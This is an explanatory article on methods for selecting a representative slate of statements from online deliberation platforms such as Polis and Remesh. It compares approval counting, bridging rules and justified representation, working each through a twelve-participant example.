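# Selecting a Representative Set of Opinions from Online Deliberation: Methods and Risks

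## From thousands of statements to a short report

Online deliberation is the discussion of a public question over the internet to inform a decision. National governments, cities and the United Nations have run such discussions on subjects from taxi regulation to ceasefires. Participants write statements, each a single opinion, comment, question or proposal, and vote on some of other people's statements. The organiser, the body that commissions the discussion, can receive thousands of statements, far more than a minister or council will read.

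Someone therefore has to choose a few statements, called the slate, to represent the rest. The mediator, the person or team that runs the discussion, is responsible for this choice, whether it is made by hand or with an algorithm. Different methods produce different slates from the same votes, so the choice of method affects what decision-makers believe the public thinks.

### The platforms

Most platforms follow a pattern that *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) divides into responding, evaluating and distilling. People answer a prompt and judge some of one another's answers, then the system turns those judgements into something short enough to use.

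Polis is an open-source web application that dates from 2012. A moderator writes the prompt and can add a few "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Participants see other people's statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of fewer than 140 characters (Computational Democracy Project, *Participants*), but they cannot reply to anyone. The software sorts participants into opinion groups using only their votes, and it reports which statements distinguish each group and which ones all the groups tend to support. The nonprofit that maintains Polis puts the ratio at roughly ten voters to every writer (Computational Democracy Project, *FAQ*), so votes are the only record of what most participants think.

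Remesh, a commercial platform, is closer to a moderated meeting. A moderator takes the group through a series of questions, often live. Participants type an answer to each question, then say whether they agree with other people's answers and which of two answers they prefer. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) explains that each round takes a few minutes and software estimates the votes participants didn't have time to cast. The United Nations has run more than 60 of these dialogues, in Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and elsewhere, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025).

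Make.org, a European platform, puts one question to the public for several weeks. *Réinventer l'engagement pour un avenir plus résilient*, on Make.org's own site, reports 38,149 participants, 1,680 statements and 481,156 votes for a consultation on ethical and sustainable clothing from February to April 2026. The mediator then sorts the statements by how people voted. In one consultation with 7,249 accepted statements, the *Synthèse des contributions du public* separated popular statements from controversial ones and set aside statements with more than 40% neutral votes as unengaging.

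Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform hosts live discussion instead. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners used it to bring together 514 Chileans for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. An automated facilitator called Alice shared out the speaking time. Selection began before the discussion, because the organisers took both subjects from an earlier national consultation.

### Too much to read

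The 2019 French national consultation, the Grand Débat, received 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that attracts 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The British analysts' pace works out at 400 responses each per month, which is slow and expensive even before anyone writes the report.

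Participants cannot read everything either. In early 2025, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to discuss the area's future. The published report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes per person. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the project, lists 3,940 statements. Even in this unusually busy discussion, the average participant voted on only about 3% of the statements. In the Make.org clothing consultation, the average was below 1%. People who cannot see what others have already said also tend to repeat it, which adds more statements to read.

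Organisers have turned to software for help. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which condenses the OECD study, covers 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. The most common use, with 15 cases, was "sense-making", in which software clusters, analyses and summarises what people submit. Virtual assistants came next with nine cases, followed by translation with eight.

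The figure of 15 is a rough guide at best. The OECD collected the cases by desk research and warns that they do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Its categories also do not match the task of selection very well. Sense-making includes grouping statements by topic, which need not involve choosing any of them. The brief lists a Finnish consultation on Polis with over 18,000 participants under "participation architecture" instead.

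### When selection happens, and for whom

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that mediators make selections before, during and after a discussion. Beforehand, they set the agenda, as in Chile, or choose the seed statements.

During the discussion, moderators decide which new statements to admit. The Computational Democracy Project advises Polis moderators to reject a statement that repeats an earlier one, and to split a statement that contains two ideas, because a vote on it wouldn't show which idea the voter agreed with. When Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there, participants submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators kept 98 for the analysis and rejected the rest as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

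Platforms also decide what people see first. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) examines the order in which platforms list proposals. Ordering is a weaker kind of selection, since a statement far down a long list is still available, but fewer people will read it. On Remesh, the software picks a handful of answers after each live question and shows them to everyone as representative of the group. The moderator sees fuller results, broken down by age, religion and other characteristics, and may change the next question in response. A slate shown during the discussion can therefore alter what people go on to say.

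Selection then produces the report. Its readers may be participants, experts, officials or the general public, often one group after another. In Bowling Green, software condensed the statements into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Volunteers then used that report to draft recommendations for the county's leaders. The leaders therefore depend on earlier choices by both people and software.

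The report can be an extractive summary, which reproduces some of the participants' own statements, or an abstractive summary, which is new text about the statements. Language models now usually write the abstractive kind. The topic summaries in the Bowling Green report are abstractive, and an asterisk marks them as AI-generated.

Many projects combine the two. In a 2024 project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues used the votes to select statements with support on all sides, had a language model rewrite the ideas in them, and then asked participants to vote on the new wording. The model worked only from the selected statements, so the text could not include an idea that appeared in none of them.

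### The approval matrix and the committee

Selection by votes starts from an approval matrix, which has a row for each of the *n* participants and a column for each of the *m* statements. An entry is 1 if the participant approves the statement and 0 otherwise. A slate is a choice of *k* of the *m* columns. The mediator usually wants *k* to be small, because a slate is useful only if people will read all of it. Even with *k* = 5, there are about 68 million possible slates from the 98 statements left in the Taiwanese discussion.

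The approval matrix omits the wording of each statement and the reasons for each vote. It also doesn't distinguish opposition from indifference. Polis records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, but an approval matrix records both disagreement and a pass as 0. A statement that 40% of people support and 60% detest then looks the same as one that 40% support and 60% are indifferent to. And since nobody votes on every statement, most entries in a real matrix are unknown, and someone has to estimate them or collect more votes.

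In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observe that choosing statements from such a table is "equivalent to electing a committee based on approval votes". In an approval election, each voter ticks as many candidates as they like, and a rule uses the ballots to fill a fixed number of seats. Here the participants are the voters, the statements are the candidates, and the slate is a committee with *k* seats.

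The equivalence is useful because voting theorists have already worked out which rules treat groups of voters fairly. Halpern and colleagues give a simple example of unfairness. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular statements may come entirely from the first set.

Statements differ from ordinary candidates because anyone can add another with almost no effort, even one that repeats an existing statement. A single idea can therefore take up several seats.

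### A small example

Suppose *n* = 12 participants have voted on *m* = 6 statements and the report has room for *k* = 3. Participants 1 to 6 (group A) all approve statements a1, a2 and a3. Participants 7 to 10 (group B) approve b1, and participants 11 and 12 (group C) approve c1. Participants 1, 7, 8 and 11 also approve the sixth statement, x. The matrix below puts participants with identical votes on one line.

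| Participants | Group | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | c1 | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 6 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total approvals** | | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Which three should go in the report? There are 20 possible slates, and the answer depends on what "representative" means.

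If "representative" means popular, the slate is a1, a2 and a3, which together have more approvals than any other three statements. But the six people in groups B and C approve none of them, so the report would include nothing they supported. The votes alone do not show whether the three statements are one demand in three wordings or three separate demands that the same six supporters happen to share.

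A statement might count as representative if it has support across groups. By that criterion, the report must include x, the only statement with support in all three groups. One of the six people in group A approves it, as do half of group B and half of group C, but eight of the twelve people overall do not. Each of the other five statements has support in only one group, so the mediator cannot use this criterion to fill the remaining two places.

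A proportional slate gives each group places according to its size. With three places for twelve people, every four people are due one place. Group B, with four members, is due exactly one, group A one and a half, and group C half of one. That puts a1 and b1 on the slate. The last place can reasonably go to either a second statement for group A or c1 for group C, depending on how the halves are rounded.

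A mediator who wants variety would choose a1, b1 and c1, since no participant approves more than one of them. Adding a2 to a1 would add no new supporters. The slate of a1, b1 and c1 is also one of the two proportional ones, but variety is a different reason for including c1. If participant 12 withdrew their approval, c1 would have only one supporter and the proportional reason for including it would be much weaker, but it would be just as different from a1 and b1.

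The next table compares four slates. Its last column gives the unrepresented share, the percentage of participants who approve nothing on the slate.

| Slate | Total approvals | Who approves nothing on it | Unrepresented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 18 | Participants 7 to 12 | 50% |
| a1, a2, b1 | 16 | Participants 11 and 12 | 17% |
| a1, b1, x | 14 | Participant 12 | 8% |
| a1, b1, c1 | 12 | Nobody | 0% |

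Each slate in the table reaches more people than the one above it but collects fewer approvals. The last slate includes at least one statement that each person approves of, but it omits x, the only statement with supporters in every group. An organiser looking for a starting point for a compromise might want x most, while one setting the agenda for a second round of discussion would probably do better with a1, b1 and c1.

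## Selecting by approval counts and by agreement across groups

### Counting approvals

The simplest way to fill a slate is the most-approved rule, which takes the *k* statements with the most approvals. Some papers call it approval voting. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, call it the "engagement" rule, because on social media an approval is usually a like or an upvote. The rule is easy to explain, and anyone who has the votes can check the result. No other slate of the same size has more approvals in total.

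All of those approvals can come from the same people, though, as they do for a1, a2 and a3 in the twelve-person example.

The excluded group can be almost as large as the group that fills the slate, as in the 51% to 49% split that Halpern and colleagues describe. If the split is 510 to 490 and eleven people change sides, the whole slate changes. A vote on a yes-or-no question has the same weakness, but only one side can win such a vote, while a slate with several places can include both. The most-approved rule can still leave one side out because it scores each statement separately, regardless of whose views the slate already includes.

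The harm is smaller when the two sides approve some of the same statements. In the Taiwanese discussion about Uber, the statements with the most overall agreement included calls for liability insurance and fair regulation, which both supporters and opponents endorsed. But a mediator who has only the totals can't distinguish this case from the 51% case.

Polis publishes a list of statements ranked by support among the people who saw each one. It also sorts participants into groups and then examines how each group voted.

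### How Polis finds opinion groups

The procedure that Small and colleagues describe begins with a table of agree, disagree and pass votes. Where a participant did not vote on a statement, the software fills in the average of other people's votes on it. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold the developers call "somewhat arbitrary". In Taiwan, close to 2,000 people took part and 1,238 remained in the analysis.

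Each participant now has a row of numbers, one for every statement. Principal component analysis then reduces each row to two coordinates, which place the participant on a map near people who vote alike. The first axis is the direction in which the votes vary most, and the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

People who cast few votes end up near the centre, because most of their entries are averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

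In the Taiwanese discussion, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore kept about 28% of the variation, and disagreements in the other 72% had little or no influence on the groups.

Polis then divides the map into groups with K-means, an algorithm that places *K* centre points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and chooses the number with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. Polis adopts a new number of groups only after it has scored best four times in a row, which stops the display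 from flickering as votes arrive.

Polis therefore reports at least two groups even if opinion varies smoothly across the map. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups*, a page of the Polis documentation, that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and that K-means can find only a limited range of patterns. The nonprofit keeps K-means because its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

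### Statements that distinguish a group

Once it has the groups, Polis looks for statements that set each one apart. It first estimates how likely a member of group *g* is to agree with statement *s*:

*P*(*g*, *s*) = (agreements in *g* + 1) / (votes in *g* + 2)

Adding the 1 and 2, which is known as smoothing, sets the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted and keeps it away from 0 and 1 when only a few people have. Polis then divides the group's estimate by the same estimate for everyone outside the group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* calls this ratio the statement's "representativeness" for the group.

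The twelve-person example is too small for the real software, which would drop every participant for casting fewer than seven votes. We can still apply the formulas if we take groups A, B and C as given and assume that everyone voted on all six statements. For a1 and group A, the two estimates are 7/8 and 1/8, so the ratio is 7. The ratio is 8.3 for b1 and group B, and 9 for c1 and group C.

The ratio is therefore highest for c1, which has only two supporters. To account for this, Polis multiplies the ratio by a statistic that reflects how unlikely the difference is to be a coincidence. Small and colleagues describe the test as essentially Fisher's exact test, which compares the observed split with random ones. If we assigned a1's six approvals at random among the twelve participants, the chance of all six falling in group A would be 1 in 924. The chance of c1's two approvals both falling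 in group C would be 1 in 66.

Polis runs the same calculation for disagreement. It describes a group by statements its members agree with, and uses ones they reject only if it finds none they agree with. In Taiwan, the selected statements showed what each side thought in its own words. The anti-Uber group's statements concerned unfair competition, public safety and lax regulation. The pro-Uber group praised the service and said Uber's drivers drove more safely.

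These lists reduce the risk that a report will leave out a large minority, but Halpern and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee its inclusion. The lists depend on the groups that K-means found. If people who share a strongly held view are scattered across several of those groups, their statement may not appear because it doesn't distinguish any one group from the others.

### Group-informed consensus

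Polis uses the same estimates to look for common ground, multiplying a statement's estimated agreement in every group. The product, called group-informed consensus, is high only if every group tends to agree. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the aim is to counter the "tyranny of the majority". A statement with 70% to 80% support in every group should score higher than one that a couple of large groups strongly support and the rest oppose.

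The next table gives the scores for the example. The last column gives the lowest approval rate in any group, without smoothing. A different bridging rule is based on this rate.

| Statement | Approvals | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Group-informed consensus | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 2/8 | 3/6 | 2/4 | 0.0625 | 17% |
| a1, a2, a3 (each) | 6 | 7/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.036 | 0% |
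| b1 | 4 | 1/8 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.026 | 0% |
| c1 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0.016 | 0% |

The slate is x and any two of the a-statements. Participants 9, 10 and 12 approve nothing on it, so 25% of participants are unrepresented, half the share under the most-approved rule. Two of the three places still go to statements with the same supporters.

The second and third places also have little to do with common ground. Only x has support in more than one group, so without smoothing all the other scores would be zero. With smoothing, a statement supported by everyone in one group and nobody else gets a score proportional to that group's size plus one. The a-statements come second because group A is the largest. A mediator working down such a ranking can pass from statements with shared support to statements with none, without any sign of the change in the list.

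Scores are also hard to compare between discussions. A statement with 80% agreement in each of two groups scores about 0.64, while one with 80% in each of five groups scores about 0.33. Every group counts equally whatever its size, so a small group can keep a statement off the list if its members oppose it together.

### The lowest approval rate

Remesh, the platform for moderated dialogues, has used a simpler bridging rule. For each statement, the software finds the approval rate in every group and keeps the lowest. It then ranks the statements by that figure:

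score(*s*) = the minimum, over all groups *g*, of the share of *g* that approves *s*

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve statement B. The bridging rule, which compares each statement's lowest approval rate in any group, selects B because its lowest rate is 30% and A's is 10%. If the parties are the same size, 45% of participants approve A and only 32.5% approve B, so choosing the most-approved statement would select A. This is a drawback of bridging, since about two thirds of participants in this case do not approve the winning statement.

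The minimum and the product can also rank statements differently. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 participants, split into groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve. If 42 of the 60 are from the large group and 18 are from the small one, both approval rates are 60% and the product, ignoring smoothing, is 0.36. If 30 are from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, so the minimum falls to 43% while the product rises to 0.43. Remesh's rule, which uses the minimum, therefore ranks the first pattern higher, while Polis's rule, which uses the product, ranks the second higher.

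This is because the product measures how often both people approve the statement when a member of the large group is paired with a member of the small one. There are 2,100 such pairs, and both people approve in 900 of them in the second pattern, compared with 756 in the first. Blair and colleagues call this view of bridging "connectivity" and the other "proportionality". The difference may be small in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two scores closely tracked each other in four Polis datasets, each with two main groups.

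The platforms differ more in how they form the groups. Polis derives them from the votes, while a Remesh project usually fixes them beforehand from what participants say about themselves. In 2023, Konya and colleagues used the lowest-rate rule to develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. They computed approval across demographic groups and passed the best-scoring responses to a language model, which drafted policy clauses. The final guidelines had 75% to 81% support among the US public, and at least 70% to 75% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Experts and a second set of participants had revised the drafts before this final measurement, so the selection rule can explain only part of that support.

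### Bridging without groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, shows that a bridging rule can do without groups. Its users write notes that add context to posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe how the platform, then called Twitter, replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm in March 2022. The algorithm assumes that each vote is roughly a sum of four parts:

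vote ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ × *f*ₛ

Here μ is the general tendency of voters to approve statements, *i*ₚ is this participant's own tendency to approve, and *i*ₛ is this statement's general appeal. The participant and the statement have positions *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ on the main axis of disagreement. The software searches for the values that best fit all the observed votes. If a statement's supporters all come from one side, the final term accounts for most of its support and *i*ₛ stays low. A high *i*ₛ means the statement has support that the participants' sides do not explain.

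In the project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues used both this score and the lowest approval rate. They worried that with many small groups, such as one for each age band and level of religious observance, a single low approval rate would exclude a statement supported on both sides of the main divide. That rate may also be wrong, because the software predicts most of the votes. The team therefore kept any statement that passed either test. The second test also penalised statements that leaned towards one side.

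About 120 people took part in the final vote. Every published statement had at least 84% agreement on each side, and the five demands to world leaders had at least 90%. All the participants were civil society peacebuilders, and the team warns against treating the figures as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

### The case for bridging

The argument for these rules began with social media. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that platforms that rank content by engagement reward people for being divisive, since anger attracts clicks and replies. They propose rewarding "diverse approval" instead, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. Under such a rule, someone who wants attention has to persuade people outside their own camp. Readers may also reconsider an unfamiliar view when they see that someone from their own side supports it.

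Ovadya and Thorburn want disagreements to become more productive, with better understanding on each side, rather than to remove conflict or move everyone to the centre. A statement that both sides support has a more immediate appeal for an organiser, because it gives them somewhere to start. Taiwan's two groups, for example, disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both wanted its drivers to have liability insurance.

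Even Ovadya and Thorburn describe the evidence for diverse approval as limited. Revel, Milli and colleagues cite research in which diverse approval was associated with less toxic and more informative comments than engagement was. Bertani and colleagues report that polarisation fell after Community Notes changed its rule. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested a version of diverse approval on social media feeds, but it used a language model to estimate what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers had not systematically validated the model's scores.

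These results also transfer imperfectly to online deliberation. Engagement on social media includes angry replies, so a hated post can rank highly. The most-approved rule counts only approvals, so a statement that most people hate will do badly under it. Engagement ranking is therefore a weaker baseline than the most-approved rule, and bridging probably has a larger advantage on social media than on Polis or Remesh.

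Participants may have no common ground. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that 1,000 people could split evenly on each of 100 statements, though it says this "never seems to" happen. The Taiwanese case fits that claim, but the claim is the developers' impression of their own tool.

### Who defines the groups?

A bridging rule finds agreement only across the groups that a person or software has defined. In the twelve-person example, suppose the organiser groups people by age instead of by their votes, with the odd-numbered participants under 40 and the even-numbered ones over 40. Half of each age group then approves a1, a2 and a3, so the lowest approval rate for these statements in either group is 50%, compared with 33% for b1 and 17% for both c1 and x. The bridging rule therefore selects a1, a2 and a3, as the most-approved rule does, and half the participants approve none of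 the selected statements.

Choosing the groups is therefore a political decision. Konya and colleagues considered using two groups, "Israelis" and "Palestinians", but this risked marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. They made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group, so a statement also needed support within that group.

When the groups are derived from votes, the organiser no longer chooses them, but they still depend largely on the software. According to the Polis documentation, group-informed consensus can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Community Notes may have a related problem. Revel and Pénigaud suspect that its algorithm tends to place people at two poles even when the votes do not divide that way, so it could reward agreement across a divide that barely exists.

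Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions of the participants instead of one. Each statement splits the participants into those who approve it and those who don't. Their method scores a statement by its support on both sides of each split and averages the scores across all the splits. One version, called pairwise disagreement, amounts to taking every pair of people who approve a statement, counting the other statements on which the two differ, and adding up the counts.

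In the example, the supporters of x are participants 1, 7, 8 and 11, and their differences add up to 16. The total is 5 for each a-statement, 4 for b1 and 1 for c1. The winner is again x, although no one defined any groups. However, the score is sensitive to repetition. Participants 1 and 7 differ on four statements, including a1, a2 and a3. If those three are the same demand in different words, the method counts one disagreement three times.

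In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, these scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's own. They are therefore a promising replacement for the single division, but the tests do not establish that participants would recognise the winning statements as common ground.

### What a bridging slate leaves out

Revel, Milli and colleagues think it plausible that diverse approval favours moderate statements, at the expense of people with more ideological views. They give the example of fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts both groups like are about one man who played for both teams, a bridging rule will fill the page with posts about him. Hafid and colleagues similarly object that seeking consensus in deliberation can obscure real conflicts and erase minority voices.

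Revel and Pénigaud give an extreme example in which 100 Republicans all agree with one another, as do 100 Democrats, but one Republican and one Democrat also share a couple of opinions. Those opinions have 1% approval in each party, while each party's own statements have 100% approval in that party and 0% in the other. The lowest-rate rule therefore ranks the shared opinions first, although 198 of the 200 participants do not hold them.

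Polis's formula avoids this result because of its smoothing, which gives each shared opinion a score of about 0.0004 and each party statement about 0.01. But the smoothing is meant to correct for missing votes, and it offers less protection in small groups. In the twelve-person example, x wins easily even though eight people don't approve it. A more direct safeguard would be to require a minimum level of overall support before a statement can count as bridging.

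Selecting for agreement across groups can also leave out whole subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that Community Notes published 27% of the notes about scams, on which people of all views tend to agree, but only about 7% of those on immigration and elections and 6% of those on Israel and Gaza. Some of this gap may reflect the quality of the notes, but *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking in different languages, also concludes that bridging algorithms may neglect contentious claims even when they are verifiable. Contentious subjects are often the reason for holding a deliberation. A report on the Taiwanese discussion that included only the bridging statements would have contained a lot about insurance and little about whether Uber should be there at all. The Computational Democracy Project's own guide to Polis discusses "the danger of engineering false consensus".

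Statements may also win broad support by being vague, because each side can read its own meaning into them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between ambiguous wording and support from both groups in the four Polis datasets, and suggests that concrete solutions may matter more. Four discussions are a small sample, though, and a clear statement can still settle very little. In Taiwan, for example, both groups treated safety as a top priority but disagreed about whose drivers were safer.

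Ovadya and Thorburn raise several objections to their own proposal. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a bridging rule would reward statements that express it. Some divides may not be worth bridging, for instance where one side rejects the other's human rights. Some also argue that even destructive conflict can drive social change. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging may need further constraints, and that critics should compare it with the systems already in use, which have faults of their own. That comparison is reasonable for social media companies choosing a ranking, but it is less useful to a mediator, who can choose among several selection rules and use more than one.

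Using more than one selection method is the most practical response to the complaint that minority views are lost. Polis already reports the statements that distinguish each group next to those that unite them. In the example, that would put a1, b1 and c1 beside x, which requires a fourth place. Remesh shows its moderators a second selection, in which each participant should find at least one response that they prefer to most others.

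Revel, Milli and colleagues look for the slate with the highest bridging score among those that satisfy justified representation (JR), which requires that no sufficiently large group with a shared opinion goes entirely unrepresented. On Remesh comments about campus protests, adding this requirement gave more participants a statement they approved of, without compromising the other measures of quality.

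## Selecting so that every large group is represented

Justified representation (JR) protects any large enough set of participants who approve the same statement. Unlike the bridging rules of Polis and Remesh, it doesn't require the groups to be defined first. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed JR for committee elections, and Halpern and colleagues applied it to the statements on platforms such as Polis.

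### How large is large enough?

If a slate has *k* places for *n* participants, each participant's equal share is *k*/*n* of a place, so *n*/*k* participants together make up one whole place. In the twelve-person example that is four people, so group B has a claim to a place and group C does not. Group A's share is one and a half places, which JR rounds down to one.

With a lower threshold, more groups could qualify for a place than the slate has places. If three people were enough, the twelve participants could split into four groups of three, each with its own statement, but the slate has only three places. To rule this out, the threshold must be greater than *n*/(*k* + 1). Some election rules use the smallest whole number above that figure, known as the Droop quota. Aziz and colleagues use *n*/*k* because it is easier to read, and note that their proofs also work with the Droop quota.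 Both give four in this example.

The mediator affects the threshold by choosing the length of the slate. The analysis of the Taiwanese discussion about Uber covered 1,238 people. With a slate of five statements, a group would need 248 members to have a claim, and with ten it would need 124. A minority of 200 would therefore have a claim only with the longer slate. The threshold also depends on who is counted in *n*. Revel and colleagues ask whether it should include everyone on a platform or only those who saw the discussion, and expect the answer to differ between platforms.

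### What justified representation requires

A slate satisfies JR if every group of at least *n*/*k* participants who share an approved statement contains someone who approves a statement on the slate. In symbols, let *A*ᵢ be the set of statements that participant *i* approves and *W* the slate. JR fails if there is a group *G* for which:

- |*G*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough
- at least one statement belongs to *A*ᵢ for every *i* in *G*, so the group agrees on something
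- *A*ᵢ and *W* have nothing in common for any *i* in *G*, so the whole group goes without.

There are far too many possible groups to check one by one, but Aziz and colleagues show that it is enough to check each statement left off the slate. JR fails if any of these statements has at least *n*/*k* supporters who approve nothing on the slate, and holds otherwise.

The most-approved slate of a1, a2 and a3 fails the test because all four supporters of b1 approve nothing on it. The slate of x, a1 and a2, which Polis's group-informed consensus score selected, passes. Participants 9, 10 and 12 approve nothing on that slate, but it still passes because only two of them support b1 and only one supports c1.

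This example shows how weak JR is. Group B is large enough for a place on the slate, but half its members approve nothing on it. JR still holds because participants 7 and 8 approve x. The slate omits b1, the statement that unites the group, so a reader of the report would not learn that a third of the participants supported it.

JR is a little stronger than the phrase "contains someone" suggests, because it also applies to every large group within a group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 participants approve a statement and *k* = 5, so the threshold is 200. Representing only one of the 400 isn't enough, because the other 399 include many groups of 200. At most 199 of the 400 can be unrepresented.

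Even so, 15 of the 20 possible slates in the twelve-person example satisfy JR. Any slate with at least one a-statement and at least one of b1 and x does so. JR therefore rules out the worst slates, but choosing among the remaining 15 requires some other basis.

The guarantee also applies only to people who approve the same statement, and people who share an opinion may approve different ones. If two members of group B approved b1 and the other two approved only a reworded version, there would be no statement that all four approved, and they would no longer be guaranteed representation.

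Revel and colleagues see the reliance on votes as an advantage over rules that represent people by race, religion or other characteristics. The mediator doesn't need to collect or guess sensitive information, and the relevant groups can change with the subject, since a city budget will divide people differently from basketball. However, JR doesn't guarantee representation to a demographic minority that has fewer than *n*/*k* members or whose members approve different statements. An organiser who needs to hear from a particular community would have to reserve a place for it or add its approval rate to the score.

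### When a group deserves more than one place

JR also treats a group as satisfied once its members have one statement they approve of, however large the group is. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and three places. Ninety-eight voters approve both *a* and *b*, one approves *c* and one approves *d*. The committee *a*, *c*, *d* satisfies JR, although two of its three places go to candidates with only one supporter each.

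Extended justified representation, or extended JR, addresses this by giving larger groups a claim to more places. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to *k*, any group of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* participants who share at least ℓ approved statements must contain someone who approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. With ℓ = 1, this is ordinary JR. In the 100-voter example, a group needs at least 67 people to claim two places. The 98 voters qualify, so both *a* and *b* must be on the committee.

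In the twelve-person example, a group needs eight people who share two statements to be entitled to two places. Group A has only six, so extended JR permits the same 15 slates as JR. Smaller groups that fall between one threshold and the next gain nothing from the stronger requirement.

### Proportional approval voting

JR and extended JR are tests that a slate can pass or fail. Proportional approval voting is a rule for choosing one, and the slate it chooses always satisfies both. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in 1895. A participant adds 1 point to a slate's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The slate with the most points wins:

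score(*W*) = the sum, over all participants *i*, of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*j*ᵢ

Here *j*ᵢ is the number of statements on the slate that participant *i* approves. Someone who approves none of them adds nothing.

The slate a1, a2, b1 scores 13, because each of the six people in group A adds 1.5 points and each of the four in group B adds 1. The slate a1, b1, c1 scores 12, one point for each participant. The slate a1, a2, a3 scores 11, because the six people in group A each add 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and nobody else adds anything.

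The table below covers all 20 slates. The same people approve a1, a2 and a3, so these three are interchangeable and the 20 slates reduce to eight kinds.

| Slate | Points | Satisfies JR | Unrepresented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1 | 13 | Yes | 17% |
| a1, b1, x | 12.5 | Yes | 8% |
| a1, a2, x | 12.3 | Yes | 25% |
| a1, b1, c1 | 12 | Yes | 0% |
| a1, a2, a3 | 11 | No | 50% |
| a1, a2, c1 | 11 | No | 33% |
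| a1, c1, x | 11 | Yes | 17% |
| b1, c1, x | 8.5 | No | 42% |

The winning slate is a1, a2 and b1, or the same slate with a different pair of a-statements. Suppose a1 and b1 have already been selected. Adding a2 would gain half a point from each of six people, or 3 points, while adding x would gain 2.5 and adding c1 would gain 2. Group A's second statement is worth half as much to its members as the first, but group A has three times as many members as group C.

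Because it is proportional, the rule therefore leaves participants 11 and 12 without a statement they approve, even though another slate would have included everyone. An organiser who would rather reach as many people as possible could give points only for each participant's first approved statement. This is the maximum coverage rule, and it would select a1, b1 and c1. Aziz and colleagues prove that among rules that assign fixed points to a participant's first, second and later approved statements, only the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on guarantees extended JR.

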